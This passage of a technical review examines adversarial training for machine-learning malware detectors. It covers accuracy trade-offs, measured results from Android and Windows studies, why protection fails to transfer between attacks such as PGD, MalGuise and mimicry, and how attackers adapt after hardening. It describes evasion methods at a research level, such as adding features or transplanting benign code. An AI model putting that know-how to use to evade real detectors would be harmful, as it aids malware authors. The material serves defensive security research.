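Their remedy, robust self-training, also uses unlabelled inputs and keeps the robust model's predictions on them close to those of an ordinary model. They proved that this removes the loss of accuracy in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR10, it improved accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs compared with standard adversarial training. Defenders usually have many unlabelled files, so the method could suit malware detection, but it cannot separate programs whose features are identical.

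Whether the replies apply to malware depends on how many permitted changes separate a malicious program from a harmless one. An attacker who can add any number of features can always reach a harmless program that differs from the malware only by additions.

### What 1,000 Android detectors lost

Bostani and colleagues made the broadest measurements for malware. Their framework, Rubik, varies the data, features, classifier and training attack separately. Over more than six months, they trained over 1,000 Android models using two collections of apps, two feature sets (DREBIN and RAMDA) and three classifiers (a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a deep neural network).

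They trained against two feature-space attacks, PGD and JSMA. JSMA is Papernot and colleagues' feature-ranking attack, and the model is usually less confident when it labels JSMA's examples benign than when it labels PGD's benign. They also trained against two realistic attacks, which make only changes that a working app allows. PK-Greedy is Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack, which uses transplanted code, and EvadeDroid needs only the detector's answers. The table shows F1 scores on unaltered apps, multiplied by 100. The training budget was between 25 and 100 changes, depending on the row.

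| Features | Classifier | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Deep network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| DREBIN | Linear | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RAMDA | Deep network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| RAMDA | Linear | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| RAMDA | Decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

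Training against PGD lowered the linear model's results the most, by 13.5 points on DREBIN and 19.5 on RAMDA. The deep network stayed at about 89 on DREBIN and dropped just over a point on RAMDA. A linear model has a single weight for each feature, so adjusting a weight to catch altered malware also changes the score of every harmless app with that feature. A deep network can make the adjustment depend on which other features are present.

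Training on realistic examples largely preserved F1 for all three classifiers. Bostani and colleagues suggest that feature-space attacks move malware to points in the feature space that no working app could occupy, which creates an artificial overlap with harmless apps. The results fit that explanation, but some of the models trained on realistic examples may have kept their F1 because training changed them very little. On DREBIN, for instance, training the linear model against EvadeDroid raised its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy by only 0.5 points.

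A stable F1 score is also weak evidence that a detector resists a wide range of attacks. On DREBIN, a deep network trained against PK-Greedy gained 63.6 points of robust accuracy against that attack but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid. The corresponding gains for a network trained with JSMA were 59.3 and 48.4 points, and its F1 score was just as stable.

About 10% of the apps in the tests were malware. At that proportion, the linear model's fall from 86.1 to 72.6 could mean that it still detected 86% of the malware but its false-positive rate rose from about 1.5% to 5.7%, or that its false-positive rate stayed at 1.5% but its detection rate fell from 86% to about 65%.

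F1 can stay stable despite a harmful rise in false alarms. In a test with 10% malware, an increase in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 1,000 false alarms per million harmless files but lower the deep network's F1 by only about 0.4 points. That drop is smaller than some of the differences between the network's scores in the table, and scores can also vary between training runs with the same settings.

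Some defenders might accept lower accuracy for a smoother decision boundary, which they expect to be harder to cross. To test this, Bostani and colleagues made random changes to training apps, within the attack budget, and measured how readily the model's prediction changed. Higher values of this measure mean a rougher boundary. The models used RAMDA features and were trained against PGD with three budgets. Their robust accuracies were measured against PK-Greedy.

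| Classifier | Roughness at 50, 55 and 60 changes | Robust accuracy at 50, 55 and 60 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.82, 0.82, 0.84 | 55.7%, 58.6%, 57.8% |
| Linear | 0.26, 0.31, 0.26 | 74.6%, 76.0%, 77.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.16, 0.13, 0.17 | 58.1%, 18.8%, 49.2% |

A decision tree had the smoothest boundary of the nine models but by far the lowest robust accuracy. Nine models is a small sample, but this one clear exception shows that smoothness under random changes does not guarantee protection, because attackers do not change features at random. Robustness seemed to depend more on whether the training attack changed the same features as the real attack. The result does not count against TRADES, whose penalty uses the worst permitted change instead of a random one.

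### Near-perfect protection at no measured cost

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy on ordinary files. It tests a method called AutoRobust on a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model reads sandbox reports, which list the files, registry keys (system settings), commands and API calls that a program uses. An attacker trained by trial and error alters the reports, the model trains on both the altered and original reports, and the cycle repeats 15 times. The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch to test the hardened model on reports held back from training.

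| Training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

These budgets are large, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. The accuracy gain of 0.1 points is too small to mean much, and the researchers attribute it partly to the extra rounds of training. But accuracy did not measurably fall, and the protection was almost complete.

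The result depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. The simulated attacker can add any kind of entry and replace most kinds, such as file names, but cannot remove entries or replace API calls, so every altered report still contains all the malware's original API calls. If those calls distinguish the malware from harmless programs, the second premise of the overlap argument fails and the defender can have both accuracy and robustness. The researchers exclude changes to source code, although they acknowledge that malware authors could use them to remove entries.

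The data probably made such calls easy to find. The 17,600 malicious programs came from only three families, which the researchers chose because they show malicious behaviour even without a network connection. A detector needs only a few stable patterns to recognise three families, but real malware is far more varied. Among the report entries that drove the model's decisions, the share of file entries fell during hardening, while API calls remained important.

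The 99.1% accuracy on clean files is also compatible with many false alarms. About a third of the programs were harmless. If the test set had the same mix and every error was a false alarm, the false-positive rate would be 2.7%, or 27,000 false alarms per million harmless files. The real rate may be much lower, but overall accuracy cannot show whether it rose or fell.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also altered reports rather than programs, because they estimated that using real programs would take about seven years instead of 45 hours. They checked by hand that a few programs could produce the altered behaviour. Their proof of robustness requires the best possible attacker for the listed changes, and trial-and-error training may not find it. The 0% result is therefore strong evidence of robustness against the attackers they trained, within a narrow set of permitted changes.

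### When the cost is large, small or absent

Adversarial training tends to greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary files when the training attack can make malware resemble many harmless programs, or when the model is too simple to separate the two. Stronger training attacks make both problems worse. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) hardened the model that identifies file types for Gmail and routes each file to a suitable malware scanner. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and to below 90% as the training attacks grew stronger. Even a two-point drop would affect millions of users. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* reports one of the largest losses among malware detectors, a drop in detection of 32 to 44 percentage points.

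Adversarial training is more likely to cause only a small loss of accuracy when the model is flexible and the altered programs it trains on still work. Most of the detectors that Lucas and colleagues trained on working Windows programs, for instance, lost only one to six percentage points of detection. Montaruli and colleagues trained their Python detector on packages with disguised source code, which made it 2.5 times as robust to such disguises. On 122,398 new packages collected over 80 days, the hardened detector found six more disguised malicious packages than the ordinary one, a gain of about 10%, but two fewer undisguised ones, a loss small enough that it could be due to chance.

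The loss of accuracy can disappear when attackers cannot remove the evidence that identifies the malware, as in the AutoRobust tests. Adversarial training can also maintain or even improve accuracy when the ordinary training data are too limited. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits when there were few training images, but reduced it when there were many.

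New malware poses a similar problem, because the training data contain no examples of it. Maiorca and colleagues trained detectors on pre-2016 malware and tested them on malware from 2016. Retraining on altered examples raised detection from 69.5% to 85.1% for one support vector machine and from 65.7% to 75% for the random forest, but the researchers did not report false-positive rates for this test. McFadden and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect on Android, where hardening lowered F1 at first but slightly improved most detectors later, as the apps changed.

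## Why protection against one attack does not carry over to another

A hardened detector can become less accurate on ordinary files yet be protected only against the attack it was trained on. For instance, most of the networks that Al-Dujaili and colleagues hardened resisted the attack used in their training but not all of the others.

### Robustness against a stated set of changes

A detector is robust only with respect to a particular set of changes. Let S(x) again be the set of permitted versions of a malicious program x. A detector is robust on x with respect to S if it labels every member of S(x) as malware. It is then also robust with respect to any other set T(x) that lies entirely inside S(x). If part of T(x) lies outside S(x), robustness with respect to S does not establish whether the detector labels the versions in that part as malware.

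Experiments test a detector only against the modified versions of malware that a particular search has found, so protection against one attack can fail to carry over to another.

The attacker may be able to make more changes of the same kind. The original example detector, for instance, withstands any two added features but not three.

The attacker may also search the same set of changes better than the defender did. Suppose the defender replaces the linear detector with a network that scores the malware 4 unmodified, 3 with *c* added, 2 with *e*, 1 with *d*, −1 with both *c* and *e*, and 2 with any other combination. A search that always adds the feature that lowers the score most picks *d* and then stops, because any further addition raises the score to 2. If the defender trains the network on the results of this search, the training data never includes the malware with both *c* and *e*,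 which evades the network.

Finally, the attacker may make a different kind of change. In the earlier example, attackers could only add features, and a single step of adversarial training raised the score of the malware with *c*, *d* and *e* from −1 to 1.4. An attacker who can also hide the call *b*, which now has a weight of 2.4, brings the score back to −1.

A defender can fix the first problem by training with a larger budget and the second by searching harder, if the loss of accuracy and the computing time are acceptable. To fix the third, the defender has to know which changes to include.

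### Small changes everywhere or large changes in a few places

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino tested a larger budget and a different kind of change. Their detector, AdvDA, adapts to concept drift, the change over time in malware and benign software that makes a trained detector less accurate. It turns each Windows file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month the network trains on older files, including malware from March to May 2024, and on 500 newly labelled ones. It learns to represent old and new files so similarly that a second network cannot tell them apart. The researchers tested it on the following month's malware, in five monthly windows from August to December.

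The experiments used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD has full access to the model and changes the brightness of every pixel by at most 2 or at most 8 levels out of 255. MalGuise uses only the detector's score, and it changes the program file by rerouting some of its internal calls and adding instructions that have no effect.

The study compared nine configurations: the undefended detector, six versions trained against PGD and two trained on files altered by MalGuise. All eight hardened versions were trained on altered newer files, but some used the older files unaltered. In the PGD versions, any changes to the older files were meant either to cause the largest error or to shift the model's prediction as far as possible. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the five windows and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

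| Training attack and treatment of older files | Success of PGD, 8 levels | Success of MalGuise | Unaltered malware detected | Training hours per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, 2 levels, unaltered | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD, 2 levels, largest error | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, 2 levels, largest shift | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
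| PGD, 8 levels, unaltered | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD, 8 levels, largest error | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| PGD, 8 levels, largest shift | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise, unaltered | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, altered | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training three detectors against PGD attacks that changed pixels by 2 levels cut the success rate of attacks of that size from 100% to between 3.2% and 28.6%. The same detectors mostly failed when the attacker could change pixels by 8 levels, and attacks on the weakest succeeded up to 100% of the time. The test attacks took 20 steps at both sizes, compared with 5 in training, so the larger pixel changes must be the cause. Training at 8 levels gave much better protection if it also altered the older files, but detection of unaltered malware fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

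Training a detector against one attack did not protect it against the other. PGD evaded both MalGuise-trained detectors 100% of the time, the same rate as against the undefended detector. MalGuise succeeded about as often against the PGD-trained detectors as against the undefended one. The MalGuise result is weaker evidence, because MalGuise evaded the undefended detector only 12.9% of the time and its success varied considerably from month to month. The researchers also attacked only malware that all nine configurations detected, between 54 and 541 programs per test, which probably left out many borderline cases. They suspect that the image network ignores small local changes. Against MalConv, which reads raw bytes, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time.

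The two attacks draw on different sets of changes. PGD's set contains every image x′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε:

max over j of |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε

MalGuise leaves most of the image alone but can change a few areas by much more than the 8 levels allowed to PGD, so it can produce images that PGD cannot. PGD changes nearly every pixel, which MalGuise cannot do. Robustness against one attack therefore does not imply robustness against the other. Li, Akil and Bertino accordingly call robustness a property of "the model-threat pairing".

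The 100% success rates for PGD are for altered images, and there may be no working program that produces any of them. The Android benchmark used by Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues therefore tests altered vectors and altered apps separately. A defender who only expects altered program files has much less reason to worry about the PGD results than about MalGuise.

For such a defender, altering the older malware as well as the newer would be a poor choice. It lowered MalGuise's success only from 5.1% to 3.2%, but the detector caught 32 to 44 percentage points less unaltered malware than the undefended one, depending on the false-positive rate. Training also took 76.8 times as long as for the undefended detector, with nearly all of that time spent running MalGuise on the older malware, even with 30 parallel processes. Altering only the newer malware took 3.2 times as long as ordinary training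 and barely affected detection. Against PGD, however, altering the older files was essential. The researchers think this is because PGD's changes are similar from file to file, while MalGuise's are specific to each program.

### Training against several attacks at once

A defender can try to cover more changes by training against several attacks together. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, did this for Android detectors with 10,000 DREBIN features. At each training step, four variants of PGD altered the malware's feature vector, and the network trained on whichever result had the highest loss. The simulated attacker could add features and hide some, such as component names and certain API calls. Li and Li show that enlarging the set of permitted changes cannot lower the highest loss an attacker can cause, so they trained on all the changes they had listed. This reasoning holds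 only if the search finds the true maximum, which PGD may not do.

Each ensemble combined several networks by taking a weighted average of their logits. In the diversified version, one network trained on unaltered apps and the others trained against different attacks.

Li and Li tested these detectors with 26 attacks on 800 malicious apps from each of two collections, DREBIN and a set of apps from 2017. On DREBIN, the diversified ensemble detected at least 89.75% of the malware under 19 of the attacks. The table compares the percentage of malware detected by this ensemble and by a single network hardened against the same four searches.

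| Attack | DREBIN, single network | DREBIN, ensemble | 2017 apps, single network | 2017 apps, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 92.0 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Mimicry of one benign app | 95.8 | 94.8 | 58.1 | 71.0 |
| Mimicry, best of 30 benign apps | 80.4 | 77.8 | 22.9 | 46.3 |
| Strongest of the four PGD variants | 71.1 | 79.6 | 42.3 | 82.8 |
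| The same, repeated up to five times | 65.1 | 52.8 | 29.8 | 72.8 |
| Repeated, with a fifth search added | 63.1 | 51.0 | 19.1 | 30.1 |

A better search over the same changes can lower detection. When the mixture of PGD variants was repeated, with each round starting from the previous round's result, the ensemble's detection rate on DREBIN fell from 79.6% to 52.8%. Running a search for longer had a similar effect. One PGD variant took 100 steps in training and up to 1,000 in the test, where the single network detected only 72.4% of the malware that variant had altered.

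Mimicry copies the features of a benign app as far as the permitted changes allow, rather than following the slope of the loss. The stronger version tries 30 benign apps and keeps a result that evades detection. The fifth search in the last row pushes malware towards parts of the feature space where benign apps are common. Li and Li suggest that no learned detector can reliably catch malware whose features are distributed like those of benign apps. This is the same overlap problem, and more varied training examples cannot solve it without adding false alarms.

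The ensemble did much better than the single network against most of these attacks on the 2017 apps, but worse against the repeated mixtures on DREBIN. Li and Li's theory is consistent with both outcomes. It shows that the squared error of an ensemble of *l* networks is at least 1/*l* of its best member's error, which limits how much averaging can help but does not guarantee that it will.

Hardening also increased false alarms. On DREBIN, the false-positive rate rose from 0.32% for the undefended network to 3.69% for the diversified ensemble, and on the 2017 apps it rose from 0.48% to 3.65%. The comparison does not hold the false-positive rate fixed, so some of the ensemble's gain under attack may come from flagging more apps overall.

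It is also unclear how many of the successful attacks would produce working apps. Li and Li tested ten apps altered by the strongest mixture of attacks in an emulator. Two did not run even in their original form. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed.

### Getting closer to the worst case

PAD, the training method described earlier, uses a second network to score how unusual a feature vector looks. If PAD works as intended, attackers should gain little from longer or repeated searches. It was developed by Li and colleagues, a different group from Li, Akil and Bertino, and its lead author also led the ensemble study. The second network learns to separate ordinary vectors from vectors in which at least half the features, chosen at random, have their maximum value. The malware detector's verdict stands unless it calls an unusual-looking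 vector benign. In that case, the answer is "not sure" and the file goes to further analysis.

During training, the simulated attacker tries to maximise J(x′), the detector's loss minus λ times the second network's score. For smooth networks and a λ large enough to give J a single peak x\*, Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the search still is from that peak after T steps from the original vector x:

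(J(x\*) − J(x_T)) / (J(x\*) − J(x)) ≤ exp(−rT/d)

Here d is the number of features. The number r depends on λ and on how sharply the two networks curve, and it cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 features, the bound therefore needs about 6,900 steps to guarantee that the search covers half the distance in J. After 100 steps, it guarantees only about 1% of the distance. Real searches may do far better, but the theorem guarantees little for searches of practical length. It also concerns only how well the attack is optimised and does not prove that the detector catches the resulting malware.

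The measured results are more persuasive. Li and colleagues tested PAD on DREBIN and on Malscan, a collection of apps from 2011 to 2018, using attacks designed to fool both networks. An attack succeeded only if it fooled both, so a "not sure" verdict counted as a failed attack. The researchers set the threshold so that the second network flagged 5% of ordinary validation files as unusual. They compared PAD with a single network trained on the strongest of several PGD attacks.

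| Attack | DREBIN, comparison | DREBIN, PAD | Malscan, comparison | Malscan, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of three PGD variants | 80.6% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 85.3% |
| The same, repeated five times | 69.6% | 88.7% | 47.1% | 83.5% |
| Mimicry, best of 10 benign apps | 74.3% | 81.2% | 60.7% | 59.9% |
| Mimicry, best of 30 benign apps | 70.6% | 74.3% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

Repeating the PGD mixture lowered PAD's detection by less than two percentage points, but lowered the comparison network's by 11 to 15. This is good evidence that PAD's training covered these gradient searches much better, but the training gave little or no extra protection against mimicry on Malscan. On DREBIN, giving altered malware ten times the weight in the detector's training raised detection under the strongest mimicry attack to 85.3%, but lowered F1 on unaltered apps from 90.4% to 78.1%. Even without the extra weight,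 PAD raised the false-positive rate from 0.45% to 2.36% on DREBIN and from 2.73% to 8.58% on Malscan.

Li and colleagues then applied three of the attacks to real apps. Of 100 apps chosen at random from DREBIN, 80 passed an automated test of their behaviour before they were altered, and 65 to 68 passed afterwards. As with feature vectors, PAD resisted the two gradient-based attacks on these apps but had limited success against mimicry, its main weakness.

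### Whether the training examples must be realistic

PAD trains on vectors that may not match any working app, but Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that effective defences require a realistic assessment of the threat, with changes that an attacker can make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches on text, Windows malware and the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) from their traffic.

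For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which uses an evolutionary process to alter program files and checks in a sandbox that they still run. The original detector caught 76.25% of AIMED's files. Retraining it on 1,500 PGD examples raised this to only 76.83%, while retraining it on AIMED's own examples raised it to 95.24%. A third method produced feature vectors that obeyed rules about the file format, such as consistent counts of imported functions, but retraining on them gave no protection either. Using 6,000 unrealistic examples instead of 1,500 made no difference.

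The botnet detectors, by contrast, did benefit from training on unrealistic PGD examples. A realistic attack left them with 0%, 71% and 85% accuracy on altered traffic from three botnets, and the training raised all three to 100%. For text, the realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms. Training on unrealistic examples, which contained misspellings, helped against these attacks, but less than training on synonyms.

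To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes. Cosine similarity is 1 if two attacks move an input in the same direction and 0 if the directions are perpendicular. Between PGD and the realistic attack, it averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnets but only 0.39 for malware. They measured size as

distance from the original to the altered input / distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class

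For malware, this ratio averaged 42.26 for AIMED and 0.02 for PGD. PGD had barely changed its examples, so training on them did not cover most of the region that AIMED reached. In the botnet data, the two attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port.

This explanation is plausible, but the malware experiment is a weak test of realism. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers made the PGD examples against a separate neural network. They also retrained the forest only once, whereas the botnet detectors faced new examples throughout training. The PGD examples may have failed because their changes were too small or because they were made against the wrong model. The 95.24% for realistic training measures protection against the same attack that supplied the training examples, so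 it does not show that realism helps against other attacks.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples do not help at a small scale, more of them never will, but a test with four times as many examples cannot support so broad a claim. Later results also count against a simple rule that training examples must be realistic. In Bostani and colleagues' Android tests, training on an unrealistic attack gave much more protection against one realistic attack than training on a different realistic attack did. But the PGD training that Li, Akil and Bertino tested did not consistently help against MalGuise.

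More recently, Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, gave up realistic examples altogether to help detectors recognise new malware families from a few samples. The method works with the 128 numbers by which MalConv represents a file internally. It starts from the representation g of a benign file and shifts it towards the new family:

m = g + αΔ

Δ is based on the average difference between the family and the benign files, with more weight on the numbers that best separate the two, and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. The detector's last layer then learns to label m as malware, although no program corresponds to m. Rullo reports that this improves detection of unseen variants and robustness against adversarially altered malware. The method deliberately places examples close to benign software, in regions that examples just across the decision boundary may not reach.

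Rullo also criticises earlier evaluations for using the same attacks in training and testing. This is fair for some studies, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues and Lucas and colleagues both tested their detectors on attacks left out of training. McFadden and colleagues' training also protected against an attacker it had not used, which they attribute to the variety of their examples.

These results suggest that whether training examples are realistic matters less for protection than whether they change the same features as the real attack, in a similar direction and at least as far. Realistic examples do this for the attack that produced them, but a different realistic attack may change other features. Unrealistic examples can also do this, but they may cause more false alarms.

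If one detector cannot cover both kinds of change, a defender could run two detectors. Li, Akil and Bertino propose training one against PGD and another on MalGuise's files, and flagging a program if either classifies it as malware. An attacker would then have to evade both at once. They have not tested the idea. It could also increase false alarms, since two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of benign files could together flag up to 2%. To keep the total at 1%, the defender would have to raise the detectors' thresholds, so each would miss more malware.

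## How attackers adapt after a detector is hardened

After a detector is hardened, malware writers can still test the new version and change their programs again. Security researchers call this an arms race, in which each side learns something about the other's last move before making its own.

### Who moves last

In the min-max formula for adversarial training, the attacker moves second and knows the defender's parameters. The attacker also moves second in deployment, because a vendor ships a detector whose weights and threshold stay fixed until the next update. Until then, an attacker with a copy can try as many versions of a program as time allows.

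Attacks also succeed more often as a detector ages. McFadden and colleagues attacked Android detectors that had not been updated since training, using only the labels the detectors returned. The attack succeeded against 70.0% of malware from the year of training, and against 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% of malware from the three following years, respectively. The tests included only malware that every detector caught in its original form, so the rise does not come from programs the detectors already missed.

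An attacker with a copy of the detector can test every altered program and see whether it evades detection. The defender mostly learns from altered programs that the detector catches, or that a customer or an analyst reports later. A successful evasion raises no alarm, so the defender may not know for weeks that the attacker has changed methods.

### What each side needs to know

*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) surveys the published attacks and defences and lists what each side could know about the other. The defender controls the training data, the type of defence, the features, the learning algorithm and how freely the detector answers queries. The attacker controls the capability set, the aim of the attack, the search method and the resulting adversarial examples. Each side fully knows what it controls but has only partial knowledge of what the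 other controls.

The survey concludes that knowing the defender's features is critical for attacks that transfer from a substitute model, and it recommends keeping the features secret, for example by choosing them at random. Later tests by McFadden and colleagues support a weaker version of this advice. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time when the substitute had the same features and design as the target, and still succeeded 78.8% of the time with different features. The three feature sets in those tests overlap, though, so a set that the attacker could not guess might protect better.

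The survey finds that effective defences often require knowing the attacker's capability set, and that adversarial training is limited by how well the defender can identify the strongest attack. Yet most of the defences it covers assume that the defender knows little about the attacker. The survey bases these conclusions on a review of many studies and did not test them.

Published attacks and defences developed in response to one another. On Android, researchers evaded the DREBIN classifier by changing a few heavily weighted features, and the same study proposed Sec-SVM as a defence. Two later attacks evaded Sec-SVM, including one by Pierazzi and colleagues that used transplanted code. A similar sequence began when attackers used substitute models to evade PDFrate, a detector for malicious PDF documents. Its successor combined several classifiers and could label a document "uncertain". Attackers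 then switched from trying to make malicious documents look harmless to hiding malicious code inside harmless documents. A third detector, which analysed what a document's scripts would do, withstood this attack but had a high false-positive rate.

These sequences are good evidence that a defence tested only against existing attacks often fails against the next one. They are weaker evidence of how criminals adapt, because researchers developed both the attacks and the defences. The literature may also overstate how often defences fail, since failed attacks are less likely to be published.

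### Testing with an attacker who adapts

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester designs an attack with knowledge of the defence and runs it on the hardened detector. A static test reuses altered programs, or a whole attack strategy, from before the hardening. Static tests tend to overstate protection because the old programs were selected for evading the old detector. Once training has moved the decision boundary past them, a good score may only mean that the detector recognises those programs. Defensive distillation looked strong for a related reason, until Carlini and Wagner adapted an attack to it.

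In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) measured how much retraining a detector once helps the defender if the attacker can then attack again. For each of three families of Windows malware, they trained a random forest, attacked it, retrained it with the successful adversarial examples added to the training data, and then repeated the cycle. The table shows the share of test malware that evaded each detector when they reran the attack against it.

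| Malware family | Before hardening | After one retraining | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% (4 rounds) |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% (5 rounds) |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% (3 rounds) |

One retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but had almost no effect for DCRat. The number of new adversarial examples found in each round also did not reliably predict when the attack would stop succeeding. For Strab, the attack found 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 in successive rounds, so a defender who stopped retraining when the number fell to 25 would have stopped too early. For DCRat, it found 155 in each of three rounds and then none.

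Jurečková and colleagues describe the final detectors as close to immune, but the experiment is small. Judging from the percentages, each test used about 50 malicious files. Each detector had to separate only one malware family from harmless files, and all the attacks came from a single tool.

The attacker may also have stopped finding new adversarial examples because it needed more training as the detector improved, and Jurečková and colleagues describe no increase. McFadden and colleagues saw something similar when they hardened Android detectors over 15 rounds, training a fresh attacker in each. With a fixed amount of training, the number of new adversarial examples fell sharply after five rounds. When they doubled that amount every five rounds, the attackers kept finding new examples until the end.

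The results of the 15 rounds also depend heavily on the attacker used in training. The table compares McFadden and colleagues' learned attacker with their greedy one, which tends to reuse a small part of its capability set. Both attackers had full access to the seven hardened detectors.

| Attacker used in training | Success of the learned attacker | Success of the greedy attacker |
|---|---|---|
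| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |

A hardened detector can look robust when it is tested only against the attacker it was trained on. After training against the greedy attacker, the random forest let through only 7.8% of that attacker's programs, but the learned attacker evaded it 77.4% of the time. Rullo similarly doubts greedy methods because always picking the most effective change produces too little variety.

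Broader training did not protect every detector equally. HCC, one of the neural networks, still missed 51.2% of the greedy attacker's programs after training against the learned attacker. Hardening also lowered average F1 on unaltered apps at first. In the first month of testing, F1 (multiplied by 100) was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 after training against the greedy attacker and 74.8 after training against the learned attacker.

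### When the attacker gains new changes

In all of these experiments, the attacker's capability set stayed the same while the detector improved. The example detector shows what can happen if that set grows. With the weights of *d* and *e* hardened to −1, the detector catches the malware even after the attacker adds *c*, *d* and *e*, so an attacker who can add only those three features can no longer evade it.

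Now the attacker finds a way to add *f*, whose weight is still −2. With all four additions, the malware scores 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 2 − 1 = −1 and evades the detector. Evading the original detector took three additions, so hardening made the attacker add one more.

Li and colleagues' survey expresses the defender's knowledge of the capability set as a fraction:

known share = changes the defender knows about / changes the attacker can make

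Here the share is three quarters, and the missing quarter decides the outcome. The defender can respond by changing the weight of *f* to −1 as well. The malware with all four additions then scores 0, so the detector classifies it as malware again. But a harmless program with *b* and *f*, which used to score −1, now also scores 0 and becomes a false alarm.

McFadden and colleagues tested the same situation with real data. They hardened the detectors using only half of the pieces of harmless code in the capability set, then gave the attacker the other half in five steps. The learned attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time with the half used in training and 91.3% of the time with the full set.

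Training against the learned attacker worked better than training against the greedy attacker at every step, but its advantage nearly disappeared. Detectors hardened against the greedy attacker let through 49.5% of the learned attacker's programs at the start and 96.1% at the end. For detectors hardened against the learned attacker, the rate was about 41 percentage points lower at the start and about 5 points lower at the end.

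This is strong evidence that the protection is tied to the changes used in training. The new pieces were the same kind of change, just more code from harmless apps. They probably supplied features whose influence the training had never reduced, as *f* does in the example. An attacker without full access to the detector might do worse than 91.3%. But anyone can download harmless apps and take more code from them, so a defender should expect the real capability set to grow.

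Attackers can also change what a program does. Rullo gives the example of ransomware that at first encrypts files directly and later does so from inside another program's process. The victim suffers the same harm, but the new version behaves differently when it runs. A defender who trains a detector only on changes that leave a program's behaviour intact would never generate this version.

### Updating a hardened detector

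Concept drift forces defenders to update their detectors even when nobody is attacking them. McFadden and colleagues point out that some of this drift is evasion, because malware authors rewrite their programs partly to avoid detection.

An update can use only a limited number of new labels. McFadden and colleagues tested a detector that trained each month on the 400 new apps it was least certain about. They compared this ordinary update with one that also included a round of adversarial training on the malware collected that month. The table gives averages over three years, with F1 again multiplied by 100.

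| Hardened at the start | Monthly update | F1 on unaltered apps | Success with full access | Success with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| No | Ordinary | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Yes | None | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Yes | Ordinary | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Yes | With adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Without updates, the hardened detectors resisted the attackers but became poor at detecting ordinary malware. Ordinary updates restored most of that performance but raised the success rate of the attacker with full access from 0.1% to 19.4%. Updates with adversarial examples kept that rate at 0.6%, and F1 stayed within a point of the best result.

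The example detector suggests how an ordinary update can undo hardening. Hardening turned harmless programs with *b* and *d*, or with *b* and *e*, into false alarms. If analysts label such programs harmless and the update moves the weights of *d* and *e* back to −2, the false alarms stop, but the malware with *c*, *d* and *e* evades the detector again. Only altered malware in that month's data would push the weights back up.

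However, McFadden and colleagues trained the attackers in this comparison only once and did not retrain them against the monthly updates. The 0.6% therefore shows that the updates preserved resistance to an old attacker, but it does not estimate what an attacker who studied each release could achieve. The difference may be large. The fixed attacker with full access evaded the hardened detectors 0.1% of the time, while the attacker in the 15-round experiment, which trained against the hardened detectors, reached 9.9%. This comparison is rough because the tests cover different periods.

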